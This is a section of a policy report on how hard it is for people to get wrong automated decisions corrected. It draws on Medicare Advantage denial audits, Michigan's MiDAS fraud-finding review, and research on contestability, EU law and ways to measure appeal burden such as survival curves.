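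### What a sample of 250 denials showed

The direct way to learn about unappealed denials is to pick some at random and check them. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and later excluded some that fell outside the study. Coding experts checked each remaining file against Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor reviewed the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the care counted as medically necessary.

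The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials across Medicare Advantage and won more than 80% of those appeals. Based on appeals alone, the share of wrong denials could have been anywhere from about 6%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. Reviewing a few hundred files narrowed that range to about ten percentage points.

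In the sample, 13.3% of all denials were wrong in this sense. Wrong denials that insurers had reversed within three months made up only 2.8% of all denials, so roughly four in five wrong denials still stood. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed. An appeals process can therefore correct every error that people appeal and still leave most errors in place, because most people with good cases never appeal.

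One of the denials that had not been reversed was for a chest scan costing about $150. The patient was 64, had a pacemaker and heart valve disease, and had seen a doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath. The insurer wanted an X-ray first. The doctors on the panel thought the scan was necessary to rule out a potentially fatal aneurysm. In another case, a 91-year-old with worsening back pain was denied an MRI for not having completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare's own rule does not require.

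The files also cast doubt on the idea that missing documents explain the reversals. An 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining waited five weeks for a scan while her doctor sent more information and appealed. The panel found that the original request had contained enough evidence, though in appeal statistics the case would look like an incomplete request that was later completed. In another case, an insurer refused a Botox injection for a bladder condition because it wanted records of the patient's earlier treatment, which it already had.

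Missing documents probably account for some reversals. Insurers overturned at least 6% of all their denials in 2019, but the inspector general estimated that 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. Some of the difference may come from denials that were reasonable until more documents arrived, from reversals that took longer than three months, or from chance, since the interval around the 2.8% estimate runs from 1.4% to 5.7%.

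Rechecking denials requires a standard for what counts as wrong. The inspector general used Medicare's coverage rules, while the insurers often used their own stricter clinical criteria. The official guidance was so vague that the inspector general could not tell whether some denials based on those criteria were allowed. Since the 2024 plan year, a rule has required insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, so the 13% figure may no longer hold. Nobody has published an equivalent check of the 4.1 million denials from 2024.

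### The 2025 figures and the missing appeal rate

A federal regulation from 2024 requires many insurers to post prior authorisation figures on their websites each year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first set, for 2025, from 14 large insurers. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

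The gap between the markets may partly reflect external review, since only Medicare Advantage sends every upheld denial to an outside body automatically. But the markets also have different patients, who need different treatments. Insurers don't have to break the figures down by service, so nobody can tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

The 67% for 2025 is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, so the difference doesn't show that the rate fell. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests, not urgent ones. It comes from the largest insurers and may include every level of appeal, whereas the 2024 data cover the first level. KFF also weighted the 2025 results by the number of people in each plan, not by the number of appeals. An insurer such as Kaiser, which had very few appeals in 2024 and overturned only 40% of its appeals in 2025, can lower the average much more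 than it would if every appeal counted equally.

The regulation requires insurers to publish the overturn rate but not how many people appealed. Without the appeal rate, nobody can calculate even the wide range that the 2024 data allow. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials doesn't have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or never received one.

The response times that insurers must publish have a similar gap, because they don't have to include how long an appeal takes. They cover only the average and median time from a request to the first decision, and the median was about one day for standard requests in all three markets. For someone wrongly denied, the wait for a correction starts at that first decision. An insurer could therefore refuse a request within an hour, spend a month on the appeal and still report a fast response time. In the inspector general's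 2026 work, a denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, which gives some idea of what the published times leave out. Many of these patients were presumably waiting in a hospital bed, for which their plan may charge them by the day.

A rule the government proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the number of requests behind each percentage and the number that remain denied after appeal. Readers could then add the successful and unsuccessful appeals to work out the appeal rate. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. A House committee approved the bill in July 2026 (Henry, *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*). Neither measure would provide a random check of the denials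 that nobody appeals.

### Michigan rechecks 62,784 fraud findings

Operators rarely recheck uncontested decisions because they have little to gain from finding more of their own mistakes. Michigan did so on a large scale after its unemployment system falsely accused thousands of people of fraud.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In many cases the software determined on its own that someone had committed fraud and imposed a penalty. In others it opened the case and passed it to an investigator. The agency then ended the computer-only findings, and trained staff have made these decisions since.

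*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers the agency's later review of 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from those years. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. Investigators had worked on the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, it reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70%.

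Some human involvement was a weak safeguard, since the agency still withdrew more than two in five of the findings that its own staff had handled. That rate is lower than the rate for cases without an investigator, but the difference doesn't necessarily show that staff caught half of the computer's errors, because the system may have sent them a different mix of cases.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report from three months earlier, explains what had gone wrong in the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals up to then, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that the person had been working while claiming benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme would soon rely on much the same method. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency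 got new information by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, new information had already arrived after the decision, but nobody had taken it into account.

In most reversals, the agency still believed it had overpaid the person but found no intent to defraud. The 70% is therefore an error rate for findings of fraud, not overpayment. The distinction mattered a great deal to the people accused, because a fraud finding brought a heavy fine as well as a demand for repayment.

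The rate also depended on who had the burden of proof. Originally, a fraud finding stood unless the accused person got it changed. During the review, the agency instead withdrew any finding that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so some people who had committed fraud probably benefited.

The 93% figure often cited in accounts of MiDAS comes from a 2016 review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The 85% comes from the larger group of 40,195 computer-only findings in the August 2017 results. Neither figure corrects the other, and the published totals don't show how far the two sets of cases overlap, so the figures should not be averaged or added together.

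### What Michigan's appeals would have suggested

The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the same period that had gone through appeals. Adding these to the 62,784 findings without an appeal gives an appeal rate of about 7%. Appeals alone would therefore have left a range of possible overall error rates about 93 percentage points wide. In the recheck, the error rate among findings without an appeal, *u*, was 0.70. This puts the overall error rate between 65%, if every appeal failed, and 72%, if every appeal succeeded.

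The agency's statement doesn't give the success rate for those fraud appeals. The closest figure is for the year to September 2016, when judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in cases of all kinds. If fraud appeals had gone similarly, people who did not appeal would have had wrong findings more often than people who did. We would expect the opposite if people mainly appeal when they have a strong case. The comparison is loose because the period and the types of case differ, and the judges may have applied a different standard from the agency's reviewers.

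In 2019, Medicare Advantage had an appeal rate of 7.5%, almost the same as Michigan's, and more than 80% of its appeals succeeded. Reviewers who checked the insurers' denials judged about 13% of them to be wrong, while Michigan withdrew 70% of its unappealed fraud findings. The two reviews used different standards, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Yet ranking the two by appeal success would have made the insurers' denials look like a much bigger problem than Michigan's fraud findings.

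The same caution applies to the overturn rates of online platforms. Each year, platforms could have independent reviewers check a random sample of a few hundred removals that nobody appealed. The reviewers would probably miss some errors because they wouldn't have the users' explanations.

### From a false finding to a cheque

Reversing the findings did not undo all the harm to people in Michigan. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but many people were owed no refund because they had never paid the penalty. According to the May progress report, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed by then. A refund also did not make up for going without money for years or losing a home.

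Compensation for that kind of harm took much longer. A class action against the state lasted almost nine years and twice reached the Michigan Supreme Court. Bridge Michigan, a news organisation, reports that the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A judge gave final approval 15 months later, and people were due to receive cheques in early 2024. Someone MiDAS accused in October 2013 would have waited more than ten years, and someone accused in the last month that it made findings by computer alone would have waited about eight and a half years.

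The settlement covered about 3,200 people and provided an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency had reversed about 44,100 findings. One person could have several findings, so these numbers don't give the exact share of people covered, but the settlement evidently excluded most of the people whose findings the agency reversed.

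## What must a person know and prove to overturn a decision?

Michigan withdrew so many fraud findings partly because, during its review, it stopped expecting accused people to disprove them. In an ordinary appeal, the affected person has to prove the mistake, and she usually starts with less information than the operator. The operator knows which records its system used, what score or rule led to the decision and what evidence its reviewers accept. She may not know which fact in her file is wrong.

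Judging from individual cases, documentation is often the heaviest part of the burden, though researchers do not seem to have compared the effort of finding documents with the time people spend on hold. A missing document can stop an appeal altogether, while a patient person can eventually get through a phone queue. Each document that a reviewer rejects also means another letter or call. In the Child Benefit case, HMRC asked parents for tickets and letters from schools when its own payroll records could have cleared thousands of those parents.

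Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that who bears the burden of proof depends on the question. Developers and operators have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the affected person has to detect the error in her own case. Good evidence that a bank's model is right 95% of the time would therefore not help an applicant among the other 5%.

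### Two responses to a refused mortgage

Suppose a bank's software refuses a mortgage to anyone whose debt payments are more than 40% of their income. Aisha, whose case is adapted from an example by Huang and Grote, earns £3,000 a month. The bank's records show debt payments of £1,350, or 45% of her income. But £450 of that is for a car loan she paid off last year, so the true figure is £900, or 30%.

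The bank could tell Aisha that it would have approved her if she had earned £375 a month more. This correctly describes how the software decides, because £1,350 is exactly 40% of £3,375. Advice like this on getting a better decision next time is called algorithmic recourse. If Aisha followed it, she might take on extra shifts to qualify for a mortgage she was already entitled to.

Contestability is the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong. Aisha would use it to get the car loan removed from her file and her original application approved. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes contestability from recourse by what changes. Successful recourse changes both the applicant's situation and the decision. Someone who contests a decision argues that her situation was already good enough and that only the decision needs to change.

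The bank could also have told Aisha that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio of 40% or less. She could then have worked out her own ratio and seen that something was wrong. Both messages are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Both are true, but only the second would lead her to the mistake, and the bank chooses which one to send. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy for errors like this: show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

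### Why explanations rarely show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* goes further and argues that the usual explanation methods can't establish that a decision was wrong, even when the operator uses them in good faith. It first distinguishes three versions of a decision.

Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if she would not. The "normatively correct" decision is to lend exactly when *y* = 1, but no bank can know *y* in advance. It can only lend when repayment is likely enough. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* would repay, and τ is the bank's threshold, the "epistemically correct" decision is

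*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank doesn't know *p* either, and its records may be wrong. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the recorded features, *x̃*. Its actual decision is therefore

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A refusal can be wrong because the record is false, because the model misjudges people with the recorded features, or because those features leave out something important. In Aisha's case, the record is false.

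Explanation methods describe how a model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's. Researchers have hoped that people could find mistakes by comparing this behaviour with common sense. A counterfactual explanation might show that the model treats two very similar people differently. A method called LIME estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score for these inputs, so it might show that a higher income counts against someone. Another method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same, and an applicant might think those conditions are a poor reason to refuse her.

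The paper proves that a conflict of this kind shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, even if her common sense is right. In a simplified version of one of its counterexamples, each applicant has a true chance of repaying between 0 and 1, and the bank wants to lend to everyone whose chance is above 0.5. Its faulty model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75.

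Ben has a 0.20 chance of repaying a loan. The model refuses him but approves an almost identical applicant whose chance is 0.26. Ben has found a real error, but the error was approving the other applicant, and the model was right to refuse him. Cara has a 0.80 chance of repaying, and the model wrongly refuses her while approving someone whose chance is 0.74. Ben and Cara can each show that the model approved a similar applicant, but this evidence can't show which of them the bank should have approved.

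The paper also illustrates the problem with a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. A model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It makes little sense for the larger loan to be safer, but the inconsistency doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid the smaller one. Of everyone the model refused, the researchers chose the applicant whose decision could be reversed by the smallest change. They had also let the model fit its training data too closely. It was right for 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. The example therefore doesn't show how often such inconsistencies occur in practice. The researchers also didn't test whether people could use explanations to win an appeal, so the paper's argument depends on its proofs.

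### Evidence that could change the decision

When a decision rests on a false record, the paper proposes that operators show people the data used and let them try corrected values in the model. This could reduce the work of finding the mistake to a few minutes. If Aisha enters £900 and the model approves her, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. But she still has to prove that £900 is correct, probably with a letter from the car lender.

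If the model may be at fault, the paper suggests checking whether equally good models agree. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a model starts from, so the same data can produce many models with similar accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If she should have been approved, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if not, 30% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

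That is a good reason for someone to look again, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the records are accurate. All 100 models would read the same false car loan in Aisha's file, so they might well all refuse her.

Sometimes the system did not use the important evidence. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might have handwritten notes or a version history that shows the essay taking shape. The paper supports considering such evidence with a theorem that using more evidence does not increase the average number of errors in well-calibrated decisions. However, the proof holds only for a threshold of 50%.

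Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A group of applicants all seem to have an 81% chance, so the bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 19% of them. New evidence then shows that half have a 90% chance and half have a 72% chance. The bank now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises to 41%. The bank may still be better off, because an 80% threshold implies that it considers a bad loan four times as costly as refusing a good customer. More evidence reduces errors if each is weighted by its cost to the bank, but an applicant might weigh the errors differently.

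Evidence from outside the system is probably the hardest to use. The model has no field for handwritten notes, so the student has to work out what might persuade a reviewer, find it and explain why it matters.

### Enough for a review, or enough to win

Huang and Grote agree that a single explanation chosen by the operator is a poor basis for a challenge, and that people should be able to query the model several times. But they set a lower standard of evidence than *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, which looks for evidence that should make an operator reverse its decision. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to start a review.

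Under the lower standard, Ben and Cara could both get a review, and the bank would have to find out which of them had a good case. This greatly affects the burden of correction because the bank can investigate with records that the applicants have never seen. The bank would also have to review more cases like Ben's, where the original decision was right.

Huang and Grote also give explanations a larger role in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, that alone may be enough for him to challenge the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* sets aside ethical objections of this kind, so the two papers don't really disagree here.

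Even a revealing explanation may need supporting documents. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Even if Behm had learned that a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to connect the score to his condition and show that the condition didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that could help, but an applicant with the same explanation and no such reports would have a weaker case.

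Testing for discrimination can also take many queries. A model might favour white men even if it doesn't favour white applicants or male applicants in general. To check two features, an applicant needs three tests, one for each feature and one for both together. With five features, the applicant needs 31 tests. Operators may have to limit queries to protect other people's data and stop people from copying the model, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers who could help people choose what to ask.

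The papers also make different assumptions about the operator. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* mostly considers a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, so the bank and a good applicant both want a correct decision. The paper does accept that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote assume from the start that an operator may prefer its errors to stay hidden. Their assumption fits Robodebt better, because the department behind it recalculated a debt partly to avoid having to correct its system.

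### Five failures, and what they do to the burden

A person needs more than access to evidence to overturn a decision. Stewart divides failed challenges into five types. The last column below is this report's interpretation, since Stewart does not sort the types by the work they cause.

| Failure | What the person faces | Main effect on the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | No reason for the decision | Adds time, because she has to find out what to contest |
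| Explanation without evidence | A reason she can't check | Adds documents, because she has to rebut records she can't see |
| Evidence without a forum | Nobody who will hear the case | Makes reversal impossible, except through a court or publicity |
| Forum without standards | Reviewers with no stated criteria | Adds time and documents, because she has to guess what will satisfy them |
| Standards without remedies | A successful challenge that changes nothing | Makes reversal impossible in practice |

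European platforms must send users statements of reasons, which mainly make decisions less opaque. A user may learn which rule a post supposedly broke but still be unable to check what triggered the software. If only the operator has the record that would settle the matter, an explanation without that evidence can leave the user unable to overturn the decision.

Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions. Among resolved cases, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, or 93%, while those without access succeeded in one of 11. Better explanations seemed to make little difference, since all four cases with detailed explanations but no access to evidence failed.

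These figures probably exaggerate the importance of evidence. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely to get access. The result is also partly circular because, in doubtful cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that are more likely to win anyway. One person coded all the cases, and a second table lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11.

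Stewart proposes letting people test the system before they go to court. Within 30 days of a decision, they could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their case. In an invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria would not have to prove discrimination first, so part of the burden of proof would move to the employer. The employer would also have to keep logs for three years.

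Because thinking up 50 tests is also work, Stewart proposes that a standard set run automatically on request and produce a report in plain language. For an ordinary data error such as Aisha's, seeing the file would still be quicker.

### The rights in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary, or EU or national law authorises it.

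The article's third paragraph, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, requires an operator that relies on consent or a contract to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but they may differ from these.

The word "solely" excludes many systems whose errors are a heavy burden to correct, because an operator can argue that its staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court did not rule on whether people can test the system that scored them.

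Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for correcting a decision and doesn't shift the burden of proof. Article 12 gives operators a month, which they can extend by two more, to tell people what they have done about a request, but an operator could meet that deadline by refusing the request. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to see their data, query the model and submit new evidence. Even if that reading is right, they would still have to prove their case.

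Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a member of staff makes the final choice. People seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 does not require anyone to review the decision, sets no deadline for the explanation, and leaves the burden of proof unchanged.

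It is less clear when people can use this right. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July. The new date for systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

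NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* describes the postponement as a change to the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so an operator could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether that argument is correct.

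### What applicants want from an appeal

All these rights and proposals treat an appeal mainly as a way to correct errors. The hiring experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* suggests that applicants want more from an appeal. Each of 1,919 US job seekers chose eight times between two hiring systems. The researchers independently varied the share of qualified applicants that each system wrongly rejected, who made the final decision, and whether applicants could have a person review a rejection.

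People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal. This was a little over half the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An appeal that fixed every mistake would rescue three times as many qualified applicants at the higher error rate, but the effect of offering an appeal was only 0.1 points larger at that rate. The 90% confidence interval for this difference was −2.0 to 2.2 points, well within the 5 points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

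Another result supports the same conclusion. People slightly preferred having AI advise a human who decided on every applicant to having AI screen out some applicants first. Only the first system lets a person see the applications the AI would reject, but people did not prefer it more strongly when the AI made more mistakes. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

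Applicants may value an appeal partly because it treats them as people who deserve a hearing. Earlier experiments cited in the study found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the outcome. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) similarly argues that people need a "credible second look" as well as accuracy to accept a system's authority.

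But the hiring experiment can't establish that this is the reason. Participants may have suspected that a system with many errors would also have a poor appeals process, which would offset the greater need for an appeal. The descriptions left out how well the appeal worked and made it seem effortless.

If the result carries over to real decisions, an operator can't justify removing appeals by making its system more accurate. It also can't judge an appeals process only by how many decisions it overturns. Someone who appeals a correct decision and loses may still gain something if a person reads her evidence and answers it, but she gains nothing if she spends a day collecting evidence that nobody reads. The number of overturned decisions is the same in both cases.

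## How could the burden be expressed in numbers?

An overturn rate doesn't measure how much work each successful appeal took, so measuring the burden requires other figures. The measure used here is an illustration with invented numbers.

### What to record about each wrong decision

Six facts would describe most of the burden a wrong decision places on the affected person. Operators could log several of them with their existing systems.

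| What to record | What the operator can log | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The dates when the decision took effect and when its effects ended | Later harm, such as rent arrears |
| The person's own hours | Time on the phone or logged in to its website | Time spent at home, at the bank or chasing a former employer |
| Contacts | Calls, letters and messages that reach it | Contacts with schools, doctors and advisers |
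| Documents | How many it asked for and received | What it took to get them |
| Levels of appeal | Every internal stage | Some appeals to outside bodies |
| Whether anyone ever reversed the error | The outcome of each challenge | Errors that nobody challenged |

The affected person's own hours are the hardest to record. Researchers can learn how long someone worked on the problem at home only by asking for the number of hours in a survey. The short scales for administrative burden don't include that question, and official estimates of "burden hours" can't replace it.

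The operator could recheck a random sample of its decisions and contact the people whose decisions turn out to be wrong, whether or not they complained, so that the figures include people who gave up. The recheck would also give an estimate of the number of errors, which usually can't be worked out from appeal figures alone.

### Hours spent and errors left standing

Let *E* be the number of wrong decisions in every 10,000. A share *c* of these errors is eventually corrected, after the affected person has spent *x* hours on average. The remaining share, *g*, is abandoned after an average of *y* hours, with people who never start counted as zero. The expected hours per 10,000 decisions are then

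*H* = *E* × [*c*·*x* + *g*·*y*]

The number of errors left standing is *E* × *g*. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Corrected | 180, after 1 hour each | 30, after 12 hours each |
| Abandoned | 20, after 1 hour each | 70, after 4 hours each |
| Total hours | 200 | 640 |
| Errors left standing | 20 | 70 |

The formula gives 200 × [0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1] = 200 hours for System A and 100 × [0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4] = 640 hours for System B. System B makes half as many errors, but people spend more than three times as many hours on them, including 280 hours on challenges they abandon.

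The formula can also show how much extra accuracy would make up for a bad appeals process. Each of B's errors takes up 6.4 hours on average and has a 70% chance of never being corrected. To match A on both hours and uncorrected errors, B would have to cut its error rate from 1% to at most 0.28%, or 28 errors in 10,000 decisions.

Uncorrected errors need their own figure because a process that corrects nothing can score well on hours alone. If B's appeal form were so bad that all 100 people gave up after ten minutes, the total would fall from 640 hours to about 17, but no errors would be corrected.

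*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) provides a precedent for counting what remains wrong after review. It measures the share of wrong answers that people never reach when they have time to check only some of an AI system's answers. A stricter version also counts wrong answers that they reach but can't repair. The equivalent share here is 10% for A and 70% for B. However, those reviewers can choose a better order for checking answers, while an appeals office sees only the cases that people bring to it.

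All these totals depend on an estimate of *E*, which may be rough. If the agency running System B rechecked 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions and found ten errors, its best estimate would be 100 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48 to 183. Even if the average hours per error were known exactly, the total could range from about 300 to 1,200 hours. If another system's range largely overlapped this one, the two systems' totals might not differ at all.

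### People who had to prove themselves and succeeded

Some people do all the work of correcting an error without receiving a wrong decision. Under HMRC's revised Child Benefit checks, a parent suspected because of faulty travel data may have to find documents, but she keeps her benefit if she sends them in time. Her case would count as correct in an error rate for final decisions.

These hours can change a comparison. Suppose System A also sends letters to 500 people because of false matches, and each of them spends two hours proving that nothing is wrong. That adds 1,000 hours, bringing the total to 1,200. If System B sends no such letters, people now spend about half as many hours dealing with it as with A, though it still leaves more errors uncorrected.

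The operator should probably report the hours people spend answering mistaken requests for proof on a separate line. Asking someone for proof while she still receives her benefit is much better than stopping it first, and a combined total would hide that improvement. Leaving the hours out would ignore the time people spend. The line should cover requests that began with a mistake, such as a false match, but not random checks, which also take eligible people's time but don't mean the system got anything wrong about them. If someone who was wrongly asked for proof never replies and loses her benefit, her case becomes a wrong decision and belongs in the main formula.

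### Cases that are still open

An operator that reports the median time to correction for closed cases leaves out everyone who is still waiting, including the people with the longest waits. Open cases were part of HMRC's reason for having no average time to reinstate Child Benefit. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. They call the unfinished cases censored, because they know how long each patient has gone without recovering or dying but not when either will happen.

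*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, a survival curve that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier introduced in 1958. Here, "survival" means that an error remains uncorrected. At each time *t* when a correction happens, let *n* be the number of people still waiting just before *t* and *d* the number whose errors are corrected at *t*. The share still waiting after time *t* is the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all correction times up to and including *t*.

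Suppose an agency wrongly stopped payments to ten people on different dates. It has corrected five of the errors, after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 weeks. The other five people have been waiting for 4, 6, 10, 14 and 20 weeks.

| Week of correction | People observed still waiting just before | Errors corrected | Estimated share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
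| 5 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 37% |

The number waiting falls from nine to seven between weeks 3 and 5 because one person's error was corrected and another person had been waiting for only four weeks when the agency drew up the table. The agency counts the second person for those four weeks and then drops her from the calculation. At week 5, one of the seven remaining errors was corrected, so the agency multiplies 80% by six-sevenths to get 69%.

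The median for the five closed cases is 5 weeks. On the survival curve, the share still waiting doesn't fall below half until week 12, so the estimated median is 12 weeks. With ten people this is a very rough estimate, but it uses what the agency knows about all of them.

If a curve never falls to half, there is no median to report. D'Arrigo and colleagues give the example of a glaucoma study in which one group had no median because too few patients got worse during the study. System B would have no median time to correction either, since 70% of its errors are never corrected. Its operator should report that the median was not reached, not the median for the 30 people who succeeded.

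Treating abandoned cases as censored is misleading, because the method assumes that people who drop out of view have the same chance of a later correction as those who remain, and people who have given up do not. Suppose 70 of the 100 people affected by System B's errors give up in week 4, and the other 30 have their errors corrected in week 12. If the operator treats the 70 as censored, only the 30 who succeed remain in the calculation at week 12, and the curve drops to zero, as if every error had been corrected.

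This mistake has appeared in leading medical journals. In *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas (2021) describe a study of the Covid-19 drug remdesivir that overestimated how many patients improved because it did not properly account for those who had died. For such short studies, they recommend counting patients who die as not improved until the end of the study. An operator could likewise count abandoned errors as uncorrected until its observation period ends. This suits appeals well because an error can still be corrected after someone gives up. HMRC's payroll check, for example, restored payments to thousands of parents, some of whom may have already stopped trying.

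The curve should cover only wrong decisions, but an operator doesn't know which open challenges are justified. It can plot the time to an answer for all challenges, but it needs a rechecked sample to plot the time to correction. The method also assumes that people who enter early and late have the same chances of a correction. HMRC began accepting confirmation by phone in late October 2025, so a parent whose payments stopped that month faced an easier process than one whose payments stopped in August. A separate curve for each month would show the difference.

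Official statistics can include open cases at a national scale. NHS England's *Consultant-led Referral to Treatment Waiting Times Data 2026-27* lists patients still waiting for treatment separately from those whose wait has ended. An agency could publish how long people with open challenges have been waiting in the same way, even before it had the data for a survival curve.

### Long waits and unequal burdens

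At the end of February 2026, patients who had not yet started treatment had waited a median of 13.2 weeks, according to NHS England (2026), and 8% had waited longer than 39.5 weeks, the 92nd percentile. Health & Protection reports that by the end of June the median had fallen to 11.9 weeks and the 92nd percentile to 38.3. The median fell by about a tenth but the 92nd percentile by only 3%, so the typical patient's wait is a poor guide to the longest waits.

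The NHS uses the 92nd percentile because its standard is that 92% of patients should have waited no more than 18 weeks. In June the figure was only 65.8%. An appeals office could set a similar standard, such as correcting 90% of wrong decisions within four weeks.

The mean correction time is less useful because a few extreme cases can dominate it. If an office corrects 19 errors in a day each and the twentieth takes 200 days, the mean is about 11 days, which describes none of the cases. If the mean covers only closed cases, it stays at one day until the twentieth closes, which makes the office look far better than it is. Software engineers have a similar problem when they measure outages. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič uses simulations to argue that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

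In a group of 40 people, only two are above the 95th percentile, so that percentile may change greatly from year to year by chance. A small operator would do better to report how many people waited longer than a fixed time, such as three months.

Breakdowns by group matter because a group can have both more errors and more work per error. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions about native speakers of the official language and 10,000 about other people. It makes 100 errors about the native speakers, which take two hours each to correct. It makes 200 errors about the others, which take six hours each because people have to get documents translated. The second group's error rate is twice as high, but its total burden is six times as high, at 1,200 hours compared with 200.

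*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) examines the burden of algorithmic recourse, which is the effort of meeting a system's requirements, such as by retaking a test, rather than of proving the system wrong. It reports that this burden can differ substantially between groups, even with classifiers designed to be fair, once the measure accounts for differences in decisions and error rates. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a system with equal error rates also imposes equal work.

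### Borrowing from reliability engineering

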